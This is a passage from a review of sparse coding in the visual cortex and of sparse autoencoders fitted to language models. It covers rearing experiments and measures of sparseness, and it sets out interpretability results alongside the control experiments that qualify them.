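Hunt and colleagues started with 18 stereo photographs, taken with two lenses about as far apart as human eyes. They cut out matching patches of 25 by 25 pixels for the left and right eyes and altered them to imitate each kind of rearing. To simulate a covered eye, for example, they blurred its image until almost no contrast remained. To simulate misaligned eyes, they took the left and right patches from different parts of the scene. They then trained three models from scratch on 100,000 patches per condition.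 The models were independent component analysis, k-means clustering and a product of experts, a probability model that multiplies together one heavy-tailed distribution for each neuron.

The table compares the cats with the product-of-experts model. With normal input, 17% of the model's cells were monocular, meaning they responded to only one eye.

| Rearing | Cats | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes of one orientation | More cells prefer that orientation | The same |
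| Horizontal stripes for one eye, vertical for the other | 53% monocular in one study, almost no binocular cells in another | 31% monocular |
| One eye covered | In an early study, 1 of 84 cells responded to the covered eye | No cell preferred the covered eye |
| Each eye covered in turn | 91% monocular in one study, 55% in another | 89% monocular |
| One eye covered most of the time | Both eyes recover, but depth perception is poor | Both eyes recover, with fewer binocular cells |
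| Misaligned eyes | About 80% monocular | 2% in the most binocular of seven categories |

The model reproduces the direction of every change but underestimates the effect of perpendicular stripes. The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the experimenters judged cells partly by visual inspection and a model cell's receptive field is never completely blank for either eye.

When one eye is covered only part of the time, a little normal vision has a disproportionate effect. Cats with one eye covered for several hours a day can still develop a normal share of cortex for that eye if they also get more than about half an hour of normal vision. In the model, the covered eye recovered substantially when only 10% of the patches were normal, and the two eyes became equal at 40%. Hunt and colleagues suggest that the model devotes some neurons to the rare normal patches because it would otherwise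 need many active neurons to represent them. If so, the brain may not need a special mechanism for detecting normal input.

Independent component analysis recovered much less, probably because it had half as many neurons. The three models' results clearly differed only in this rearing condition, and the difference favours an overcomplete dictionary.

In the model trained on stripes, neurons tuned to the familiar orientation became more selective. Experiments available in 2013 gave conflicting results on whether this happens in cats, but a later experiment supports it. *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals* (2015) describes kittens that wore goggles restricting them to one orientation. Neurons tuned to that orientation became more selective, and neurons tuned to other orientations became less selective. The model also predicts more monocular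 cells for vertical edges than for horizontal ones, but in 2013 Hunt and colleagues knew of no experiment that had found this in animals.

When the two striped conditions included no normal input, most of the models' neurons lost their preference for orientation, so Hunt and colleagues made 10% of the patches normal in both. They say that the models "favor nurture at the expense of nature", and suggest that the normal patches might stand in for the structure that exists before the eyes open, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown this.

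The study shows that the receptive fields neurons develop depend on the statistics of the input, roughly as sparse coding predicts. It doesn't show how those fields develop, because the models learn from scratch and Hunt and colleagues compare only the final receptive fields. The course of development could matter too. Experiments on ferrets, for example, found that activity in the primary visual cortex becomes less sparse as the animals develop, which seems odd if the cortex is learning a sparse code. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, reply that activity in some sparse coding models also becomes less sparse during learning. The ferret results therefore don't contradict sparse coding, but this also means that a rise or fall in sparseness is weak evidence by itself about whether the cortex is learning a sparse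 code.

Hunt and colleagues also designed a new rearing experiment in which an animal would mostly see visual noise. Each point in the noise would vary independently, and a few would be much brighter or darker than the rest. In the models, this noise produced tiny receptive fields with little preference for orientation, even when half of the input was natural scenes. Ordinary Gaussian noise had a much weaker effect. If an animal's neurons changed in this way, it would be striking evidence that the visual cortex learns sparse structure from its input.

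### Rival explanations of oriented receptive fields

Independent component analysis doesn't use an overcomplete dictionary, and k-means clustering doesn't add atoms together at all. Yet both developed much the same receptive fields as the product of experts in most of Hunt and colleagues' simulations. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, offer an explanation for this kind of agreement. They show that many models of receptive fields, including sparse coding and independent component analysis, use versions of one learning rule:

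change in w ∝ x·f(wᵀx)

Here x is the input to a neuron and w is the list of its input weights. The function f combines how strongly the neuron responds to its total input with how much its synapses change for a given response. For sparse coding with a single neuron, the error-reducing rule takes this form, apart from a term that keeps the weights from growing without limit.

The rule moves the weights towards a pattern that maximises the average of F(wᵀx), where F is the integral of f. Suppose the neuron's total input from one pattern is 1 or −1, equally often, and from another is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise 2 or −2, equally often. Both have a variance of 1, so a linear rule, f(u) = u, gives them the same average. With f(u) = u³, F(u) is u⁴/4, which averages 1/4 for the first pattern and 1 for the second. If the neuron instead responds only to input above a threshold of 1,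 in proportion to the excess, the averages are 0 and 1/16. Both nonlinear rules therefore favour the pattern that is usually absent and occasionally strong.

In whitened photographs, localized edges are patterns of this kind. Brito and Gerstner used five functions from existing models to compare them with random patterns and with edges that extend across the whole patch, and localized edges scored highest with all five. They estimate that about half of all possible functions would favor localized edges. Most of the rest lead to random-looking patterns.

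A single neuron can learn an oriented receptive field in this way, so learning one doesn't require an overcomplete dictionary or competition. Competition makes different neurons learn different positions, angles and shapes. But Brito and Gerstner found that the number of neurons and the preprocessing affected these shapes more than the choice of function did. When they preprocessed images with the filter from the original sparse coding studies, which whitens only approximately, small networks learned spread-out patterns like principal components, while networks of 1,000 neurons also learned localized ones. The match to the variety of real cells is therefore less specific to sparse coding than it looks.

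The same applies to some of the rearing evidence, since Brito and Gerstner also got monocular receptive fields when they simulated misaligned eyes with their general rule. Their theory would probably share Hunt and colleagues' prediction for the proposed noise experiment, because single points would be the patterns that are usually weak and occasionally strong. The experiment could rule out learning that depends only on pairwise correlations, but a positive result would fit both sparse coding and the broader family of rules.

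AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, developed edge detectors in its first layer while learning to label photographs, without a sparse coding objective. When Wu and colleagues used patterns from this layer to predict the responses of their macaque neurons, the patterns did worse than the sparse dictionary but better than Gabor patterns. The researchers think both kinds of training find features that cover the structure of natural scenes well. Finding edge detectors in both brains and artificial networks is therefore weak evidence for a shared coding strategy, because both learn from scenes full of edges. Olshausen and Field made a similar point in 1996, writing that their result "should not come as a surprise" given the structure of natural images.

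A good match of receptive fields is still evidence that sensory neurons pick out features that are usually absent and occasionally strong, which principal components would not predict. Each such neuron is sparse in that it rarely responds strongly. Brito and Gerstner distinguish this from a second kind of sparseness, in which only a few neurons respond to any one stimulus. The two need not occur together. In Dodds and DeWeese's overcomplete dictionaries, individual units were typically sparser for photographs than for speech, but a typical segment of speech activated a smaller share of the units than a typical patch of a photograph did. The size of these differences depends on the preprocessing. The theorems about recovering codes require the second kind, and testing for it means counting how many neurons respond to the same stimulus.

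## What recordings say about whether brain codes are sparse

Counting how many neurons respond to the same stimulus was difficult until recently, because physiologists mostly recorded from one neuron at a time. They could measure how many images a neuron responded to, but had to infer how many other neurons were responding at the same time. Microscopes that film a thousand neurons at once have made the count possible in mice and monkeys. The counts are low, but they depend heavily on how a response is defined. A low count also doesn't by itself show that the cortex is organised to keep activity sparse.

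### Two kinds of sparseness

A neuron has high lifetime sparseness if it responds to few stimuli, and a population has high population sparseness if few of its neurons respond to any one stimulus. The two can differ. If all four neurons in a population respond to the same one of 100 images and to no others, each has high lifetime sparseness, but that image activates the whole population. If one neuron responds to every image while the other three stay silent, population sparseness is as high as it can be, but the active neuron isn't selective at all. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) point out in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* that the two kinds of sparseness agree on average if the neurons are statistically independent.

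The most common measure of both is the Treves–Rolls index, usually in the rescaled form that Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, introduced:

S = [1 − (Σrᵢ/N)² / (Σrᵢ²/N)] / (1 − 1/N)

The rᵢ are one neuron's responses to N stimuli for lifetime sparseness, and N neurons' responses to one stimulus for population sparseness. The responses (4, 0, 0, 0) have a mean of 1 and a mean square of 4, so S = (1 − 1/4)/(1 − 1/4) = 1, the maximum. For (1, 1, 1, 1), the mean and the mean square are both 1, so S = 0.

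A cruder measure is the share of stimuli that drive a neuron above half its peak response. The table compares the two measures for one neuron's responses to four images.

| Responses | Treves–Rolls index | Images above half the peak |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 of 4 |
| (3, 2, 1, 0) | 0.48 | 2 of 4 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| (5, 1, 1, 1) | 0.57 | 1 of 4 |

The last row is the first row with 1 added to every response. This constant background lowers the index from 1 to 0.57 but doesn't change the cruder measure. This matters because background activity is hard to measure with some recording methods.

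*A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, the paper that introduced SAILnet, acknowledges that there is no agreed threshold above which a code counts as sparse. For reference, a population whose responses follow an exponential distribution, with many weak responses and progressively fewer strong ones, has an index of 0.5. A large population in which a fraction *a* of the neurons respond equally and the rest are silent has an index of about 1 − *a*.

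### Few neurons respond strongly to a natural image

Vinje and Gallant recorded from 61 neurons in the primary visual cortex of two awake macaques. The monkeys watched films that imitated what passes over a neuron's receptive field as an animal looks around a natural scene. Lifetime sparseness averaged 41% when a film covered only the receptive field, and rose to 52%, 61% and 62% when the film was two, three and four times as wide. Where the surroundings had a significant effect, they suppressed the response about 4.5 times as often as they increased it. The wider films also made different neurons' responses less alike.

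A competitive circuit would produce roughly this result, because a wider film activates more neurons that can inhibit the one under study. The result is weaker evidence that the sparseness comes from a match between the neurons and natural scenes. In 22 neurons, Vinje and Gallant found no significant difference in sparseness between responses to natural films and responses to random sequences of gratings. Some of the sparseness came from brief bursts of activity after each simulated eye movement. Averaging the responses over each fixation reduced the sparseness index to 23% for the smallest films and 45% for the largest, though it still rose with film size.

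They recorded these neurons separately, so they measured population sparseness only indirectly. Tang, Zhang and colleagues measured it directly in two awake macaques in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes* (2018). They gave neurons near the surface of the primary visual cortex a protein that glows more brightly when the cell fires, and filmed 1,225 neurons in one monkey and 982 in the other. Each monkey saw 2,250 patches of natural photographs three times. On average, only 6.0 neurons in the first monkey and 4.1 in the second responded to an image at more than half their peak response, or about 0.5% of each population.

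Many of the neurons were highly specific. One responded most when its receptive field covered the lower rim of a cat's eye, and tests with artificial patterns confirmed that it preferred that kind of curve. This specificity is consistent with a very overcomplete dictionary, since neurons in the primary visual cortex outnumber their inputs from the thalamus by at least 200 to one.

Tang and colleagues also found that the average neuron responded above half its peak to 0.49% of the images in one monkey and 0.41% in the other. With this measure, these averages have to match the average percentage of neurons responding to each image, because both count the same pairs of neurons and images. In the first monkey, six neurons for each of 2,250 images makes 13,500 pairs, or about 11 images for each of the 1,225 neurons. Tang and colleagues nonetheless present the close match as evidence that population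 and lifetime sparseness are comparable.

The figure of 0.5% also depends on the number of images. A neuron's highest response can only go up as more images are shown, so the share of its responses that exceed half the peak tends to fall. With a single image, every neuron would be at its peak and the code would look completely dense. This may partly explain why Tang and colleagues found about ten times the sparseness that earlier studies had inferred. But they counted only neurons that responded clearly to at least one image, and including silent cells would have lowered the percentage further.

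A few strong responses carry a lot of information for their number, but many weaker ones add to it. Tang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which of 2,250 images a monkey had seen. Using all the neurons, it was right 54% of the time for the first monkey and 38% for the second, compared with 0.04% by chance. When they kept only the strongest 0.5% of responses and set the rest to zero, accuracy fell to 28% and 21%. Removing only those strongest responses also cut accuracy by about half. But reaching 99% of the full accuracy required the top 40% of responses in one monkey and the top 30% in the other.

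Yoshida and Ohki (2020), in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, reached a stronger conclusion in mice. They recorded a median of 560 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of 14 anaesthetised mice while showing them 200 natural images. About 85% of the neurons responded to at least one image, but only 2.5% responded to any given image. In three awake mice, 1.5% did. A moving grating in any one direction activated 12.5% of the neurons, so the low response to each image was not simply due to unresponsive neurons.

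They then reconstructed each image from a weighted sum of the neurons' responses. About 20 strongly responding neurons were enough for the best reconstruction, and adding the rest made it slightly worse. The same neurons didn't respond every time, and single responses to an image had a correlation of only 0.40 with the average response pattern. Single reconstructions still had a correlation of 0.85 with the average reconstruction. Several neurons with overlapping receptive fields covered each part of the image, so when one failed to respond, others could still represent that part. An overcomplete dictionary provides this kind of overlap.

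The reconstructions were rough, however. Their typical correlation with the original image was 0.33, and they captured almost none of the fine detail. Twenty neurons may be enough for a blurry picture but not for everything the animal can see. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* used a much finer task, in which gratings differed in orientation by at most four degrees. In recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice, the information about orientation kept growing as the analysis included more neurons.

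Estimates of sparseness from Yoshida and Ohki's data also depend heavily on the measure. Only 2.5% of the neurons responded significantly to an image, but the Treves–Rolls index of population sparseness was just 0.36. If all the active neurons had responded equally, that index would mean that 64% of them were active. The measures probably differ because many responses are too weak or unreliable to pass a significance test but still count toward the index. Theorems about codes with at most k nonzero entries apply only if the other entries are zero or negligible noise, and neither measure establishes that.

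The more recent paper *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes recordings from 453 neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques and 394 in V4, a later visual area. Within each area, neurons ranged along a continuum from very sparse to not sparse at all. A neuron at the non-sparse end could signal one feature by firing more than usual and another by firing less. A dictionary with non-negative weights would need two atoms for such a neuron, and a count of strongly active neurons would miss half of what it signals.

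The best-known selective neurons are in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, where surgeons sometimes place electrodes in patients with epilepsy. Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005) found neurons there that responded to different pictures of the same person, including one that became known as the "Jennifer Aniston neuron". Zhou and Klindt suggest that their theorem about non-negative, energy-saving networks may explain such cells. But a patient is very unlikely to have only one neuron for the actress, because a few electrodes would almost never find it among many millions. More probably, many neurons respond to her, and each also responds to other things the patient wasn't shown. These cells are good evidence of high lifetime sparseness over the pictures tested, but they don't show that each neuron stands for one concept.

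### Development and anaesthesia

Low activity could be a by-product of neurons being selective. Berkes and colleagues argued that if the cortex actively makes its code sparse, sparseness should increase as a young animal learns from visual experience and should be highest when the animal is awake. They found that sparseness decreased as young animals gained visual experience and was lowest when the animals were awake.

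Recordings to test the first prediction came from the primary visual cortex of 15 ferrets watching scenes from a film. The youngest, at 29 or 30 days old, had just opened their eyes, and the oldest were adults of up to 151 days. Lifetime sparseness, population sparseness and the share of recording sites inactive at a given moment all fell with age, with rank correlations of −0.65, −0.75 and −0.79 respectively. Activity at different sites also became more interdependent, whereas a code that removes redundancy should make it less so.

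Zylberberg and DeWeese replied that training moves a sparse coding model toward a level of sparseness determined by its settings. If the model's activity starts out sparser than that, it becomes less sparse as the model learns. In SAILnet, this happens when the neurons start with high thresholds and strong inhibition. The final receptive fields match those of macaques equally well whether sparseness rose or fell during training.

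Olshausen and Field's original model behaves similarly if its atoms start out short, because a neuron with a shorter atom needs a stronger input to respond. For a single atom of length a, and an input that is s times a unit vector in the atom's direction, the cost is (s − az)² + λz. The best weight z is positive only if s is greater than λ/(2a). With λ = 0.2 and an atom of length 1, the neuron responds whenever s is above 0.1. With an atom of length 0.1, s has to exceed 1, so few inputs activate the neuron. As training lengthens the atoms, more neurons respond.

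The reply works only if a young ferret's cortex starts out sparser than an adult's, and the models don't explain why it would. Zylberberg and DeWeese also concede that growing correlations between neurons are hard to reconcile with redundancy reduction, and that differences between awake and anaesthetised animals may be another problem.

Those differences come from Berkes and colleagues' second test. In sparse coding models, competition through connections between neurons keeps activity sparse. In the earlier example of two atoms 60 degrees apart, an input equal to the first atom gives responses of (1, 0.5) without competition and (1, 0) with it, and the Treves–Rolls index rises from 0.2 to 1. The anaesthetic isoflurane appears to disrupt connections within the cortex more than input from the eyes, so it should make the code less sparse, as weakening the connections did in the researchers'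 model. In three rats, however, all three measures of sparseness rose as the anaesthesia deepened.

A drop in background activity could explain some of this. The anaesthetic lowered firing rates and suppressed background noise, and subtracting a constant from every response raises the index, as when (5, 1, 1, 1) becomes (4, 0, 0, 0). The drop probably can't explain all of it, because the share of inactive sites also rose, and Berkes and colleagues defined that measure so that a constant shift wouldn't affect it. In Yoshida and Ohki's mice, by contrast, a smaller percentage of neurons responded in the awake animals than in the anaesthetised ones, although the two groups had different fluorescent indicators. The effect of anaesthesia may therefore depend on the species, the drug or the measure.

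None of this contradicts the low counts. Berkes and colleagues agree that activity in the visual cortex is quite sparse, and their electrodes picked up several cells at once, which makes activity look denser than it is. They dispute that learning and competition make it sparser. Their objection counts against the claim that brains use sparse dictionaries as a strategy, but it matters much less to a researcher who only wants to fit a dictionary to recordings.

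Spanne and Jörntell (2015) also dispute the usual functional case for sparse codes, arguing that such codes generalise poorly. If different inputs activate almost entirely different neurons, what another brain area learns from one input will hardly carry over to the next. In Yoshida and Ohki's anaesthetised mice, two images shared only about 5% of their responsive neurons. The objection is strongest for codes in which even similar inputs share few neurons. The images shown to the mice came from varied scenes, so we can't infer from the low overlap how many neurons two views of the same object would share.

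### A high-dimensional code can be sparse or dense

The largest recordings have mostly addressed the number of dimensions in which a population's activity varies, rather than its sparseness. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) analysed responses to natural images in awake mice. Their data set, *Recordings of 10,000 neurons in visual cortex*, covers 2,800 such images. They found that the variance of the nth principal component was proportional to 1/n. If this held exactly for 2,800 components, the first ten would account for 34% of the variance, the first 100 for 61%, and the other 2,700 for the remaining 39%. The pattern persisted after whitening, so it doesn't simply reproduce the statistics of natural images.

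This result is sometimes contrasted with sparse coding, and it does conflict with one idea behind it, that a code should remove all redundancy. Such a code would have uncorrelated responses, and if the neurons also had equal variance, every component would have the same variance. Stringer and colleagues point out that correlated, lower-dimensional activity is less efficient but more robust, and the 1/n pattern lies between these two extremes.

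But we can't tell from the pattern whether the code is sparse. Suppose each of four images activates a different neuron, with responses such as (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 0). Then replace the four responses with (2, 2, 2, 2), (2, −2, 2, −2), (2, 2, −2, −2) and (2, −2, −2, 2), where negative numbers mean activity below a baseline. The second set is a rotation of the first, so the distances between the responses and the variances of the principal components stay the same. Yet the Treves–Rolls index, calculated from the absolute values of the responses, falls from 1 to 0.

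Dimension describes the responses to all the images together, whereas population sparseness describes the response to a single image. Yoshida and Ohki make the same distinction, suggesting that a few neurons can represent each image while representing the full set still takes many dimensions.

Later studies found similar patterns in other species. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that the variance in a macaque's primary visual cortex also fell roughly as 1/n, although the exponent is uncertain because the data covered only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* argues that the human visual cortex also uses far more than a few leading dimensions. Such patterns are difficult to estimate from noisy responses when there are more neurons than trials, so *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population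 responses in the visual cortex* developed new statistical tools to reanalyse the mouse data.

### Mixed selectivity and superposition

High dimension is also the proposed advantage of mixed selectivity. Suppose a monkey has to press the left button if it sees object A under rule 1 or object B under rule 2, and the right button otherwise. One neuron responds only to the object, with a = 0 for A and a = 1 for B. Another responds only to the rule, with b = 0 for rule 1 and b = 1 for rule 2. The four situations are the corners of a square, and the two that require the left button are diagonally opposite. No straight line separates them from the other two, so no weighted sum of a and b with a threshold can choose the correct button in all four situations.

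Adding neurons that respond to weighted sums of a and b doesn't help, because the four points stay in a plane. Adding one neuron that combines a and b nonlinearly, with activity ab, moves one of the four points out of the plane, because this neuron responds only to object B under rule 2. A readout can then add the three neurons' activities with weights to get a + b − 2ab, which is 0 when the monkey should press left and 1 when it should press right. The activity now spans three dimensions, the most that four situations can have, so a simple readout can learn any division of the situations into two groups.

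Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found signs of this in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the activity they recorded reached the highest dimension their method could detect, but only after they enlarged the population by resampling the neurons. A simulated population with the same amount of noise, in which each neuron responded to a single variable, stayed below that maximum.

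Superposition does almost the reverse, saving neurons by fitting more features into fewer dimensions, as the three atoms in the plane fit three features into two. This depends on few features being active at once, and reading them back accurately usually takes a nonlinear decoder. In the monkey's task, every variable has a value on every trial, and the mixing adds dimensions so that a linear readout can be flexible. A neuron that responds to several things could belong to either kind of population, so finding one isn't evidence of superposition.

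Mixing can make a combination of variables easier to classify, but it can also make the separate variables harder to recover. The survey describes an analysis by Orhan and Ma (2015) of neurons that average two stimuli. They found that averaging harmed recovery more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses did. Their results cover linear and unbiased estimators, so they don't apply to a decoder that uses a threshold to suppress interference, as models of superposition do.

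A dictionary can describe the monkey's neurons exactly only if it has an atom for "object B under rule 2" as well as atoms for "object B" and "rule 2". A researcher who fits a dictionary to prefrontal recordings should therefore expect some atoms for combinations, and shouldn't treat them as a failure to separate the true features.

### Whether single neurons matter

If all that matters is what a linear readout can extract from a population, any rotation of the activity would work equally well, like the rotation of the four-neuron code. There would then be no reason to expect single neurons to respond to single features. A rotation can make every neuron polysemantic even when the features are at right angles and there are enough neurons for all of them, so polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition.

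Sparseness is different because a rotation destroys it. If brains use sparse codes, the directions in which single neurons respond should be special, and neurons in different brains should tend to share them. Khosla and colleagues (2024) report finding such directions, which they call privileged axes, in both biological and artificial networks. Zhou and Klindt cite this as evidence that the selectivity of individual units recurs across brains. This evidence counts against the view that only the population matters and favours the view that individual neurons hold the code. It doesn't establish sparseness, since neurons could share preferred directions and still respond to most stimuli.

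Zhou and Klindt tested a related prediction in the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area whose neurons respond to objects and faces. If an easily interpretable neuron represents a real feature of the world, another animal's brain should contain a similar neuron. They used the responses of 58 neurons in one macaque and 110 in another to 3,200 images. They scored each neuron's interpretability automatically and compared that score with how strongly the neuron's responses correlated with those of its best match in the other animal.

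The relationship was positive in both directions but weak, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.14, neither statistically significant. With so few neurons, the recordings may not include the best match for a given cell, so the test is weak evidence either way. A stronger test would need recordings as large as those from the primary visual cortex, but from an area where researchers expect single neurons to represent whole objects.

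## Dictionaries fitted to artificial networks, and the controls

A dictionary is much easier to test on an artificial network than on a brain, because a researcher can record every neuron on billions of inputs, change any neuron's activity, and fit a second dictionary to the same data. Researchers found many learned features that people can understand, but controls then showed that being understandable is weaker evidence than it first seemed. The controls bear on three separate claims: that dictionaries are useful, that their atoms are unique, and that the network computes with those atoms.

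### What the dictionaries found

When Yun and colleagues fitted a dictionary to BERT in 2021, they interpreted each atom by reading the text that gave it the largest weights. This is slow, and later dictionaries had too many atoms to interpret this way. Researchers therefore turned to automated scoring, in which one language model describes a feature and another predicts its activity from the description. O'Neill and colleagues used GPT-4o for this kind of scoring. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used automated scoring to show that sparse autoencoders find features in a language model that are easier to interpret than directions found by other methods.

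In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that researchers did not yet understand. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 atoms. They argue that the typical feature in this dictionary is interpretable, and that several features they examined closely have specific effects on the output and do not correspond to any single neuron.

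They had first tried to make a dictionary unnecessary by training networks with very sparse activity, but the neurons stayed polysemantic because training on next-word prediction favours such neurons even when the network isn't storing overlapping features. Suppose four situations, A to D, are equally common, each is followed by a different word, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only in A, the network predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, but its average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

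Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active for each token (the word or piece of a word that a model processes at one step), and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the atoms in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so roughly 12 million were active at least once.

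Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, described 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predicted their activity, and the features scored significantly higher on average. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues checked in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in an earlier layer correlated above 0.3 with the feature, so the autoencoder wasn't simply rediscovering neurons. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although they trained the dictionary only on text. They showed that the bridge was nearly always present when this feature was strongly active. They found it much harder to measure how reliably a feature becomes active when its concept is present, and later work showed that this is a serious gap.

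### Changing a learned feature

Templeton and colleagues also held features at chosen values while Claude produced text. One feature is active on many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variable names and division by zero. It responds to misspelled variables in Python, C and Scheme, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When they held it at three times its normal maximum, Claude reported an error in a correct program. When they held it at minus five times that maximum and gave Claude a faulty program, Claude answered with the output the program would have produced without the mistake.

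This is strong evidence that the direction affects how Claude handles errors in code, but weaker evidence that Claude uses this particular atom as a unit. The autoencoder's codes never contain a negative weight, so the second intervention put the network in a state the dictionary doesn't describe. A push several times larger than normal also changes everything later layers read from overlapping directions, so an atom that only partly matches the network's own direction could have a similar effect.

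### Dictionaries for random networks

If readable features reflect what a network has learned, an untrained network shouldn't have many of them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They fitted autoencoders to the trained models and to versions with random weights, some of which kept the trained word vectors.

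For 100 random features from each autoencoder, a language model read the feature's description and judged whether the right tokens were marked in passages of text. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. Heap and colleagues also replaced every word's vector with fresh random noise each time the word appeared. The scores then fell to about chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

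The last result suggests that the readable features in a random network arise because a word has the same vector each time it appears. Even random layers will usually turn that vector into similar activity each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for the word, and that feature is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract. The interpretability score does not capture this difference between trained and random networks.

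Bricken and colleagues, however, had found that automated scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues also got relatively low scores for their smallest random models. Karvonen and colleagues studied chess-playing networks and found that autoencoders extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because useful concepts in chess, unlike words in a text, needn't be rare.

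This control weakens the claim that the network computes with the atoms, because a high score can come from structure in the text. It matters little for the claim that dictionaries are useful, since someone sorting text by topic may not care where the structure came from. The problem would be just as serious with a brain, because a dictionary fitted to recorded neurons could contain readable features that reflect the pictures the animal saw, whatever its neurons do with them.

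### Dictionaries with random atoms

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. Most of their tests used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 atoms. In one version, each atom could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. (Cosine similarity is the overlap between two directions: 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.)

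| Test | Fully trained | Atoms kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from a feature's description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a known concept, such as sentiment, from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, a successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still producing text in which Parisians speak French.

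These results are less damaging than they look, because an atom can learn a great deal while keeping a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction. Such an atom can be 0.8 times that direction plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it, so it can have a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature in the network. That is a very good match, since two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

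The versions that kept one part completely random are a fairer test, and they did worse. With the atoms fixed, the autoencoder reconstructed 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts. With the encoder's directions fixed, it reconstructed 60% and scored 0.63. Fixed random atoms still matched the trained ones in detecting known concepts, with an accuracy of 0.70 at one level of sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance. None of the versions was entirely random, since the encoder could still learn when the atoms were fixed, and vice versa.

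Another of their experiments used artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found only three. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other types 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

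This test is hard because the data have only 100 dimensions, while the k·log(n/k) formula from compressed sensing gives about 101, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. But TopK's success when all the atoms were equally common shows that they were recoverable in that case, so the difficulty of the test can't fully explain the other autoencoders' poorer results. As Tang and colleagues' analysis also implies, a good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right atoms.

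Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. That seems right. The results again mainly weaken the inference from good scores to the network's own features. They also weaken some claims that autoencoders are useful, since training one to detect concepts isn't worthwhile if it does no better than random atoms.

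### Different dictionaries from the same data

If atoms can stay near their starting points and still score well, dictionaries with different starting points may well end up different. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 atoms, on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a unique partner in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoding weights and matching by atoms gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

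The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. Dictionaries of about 131,000 atoms fitted to Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Most of the features missing from a second dictionary were therefore missing from all eight of the others.

Unshared features score lower for interpretability on average, but some are very clear. One, with an interpretability score of 0.865, responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest partner in the other dictionary has an unrelated meaning. A single training run can therefore miss features that would make sense to a person.

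The training method affects how much two dictionaries overlap. Longer training increased the overlap, while more atoms or more active features reduced it. Autoencoders with the older ReLU encoder were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common. But TopK was by far the best at recovering known features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, so it is hard to choose an encoder.

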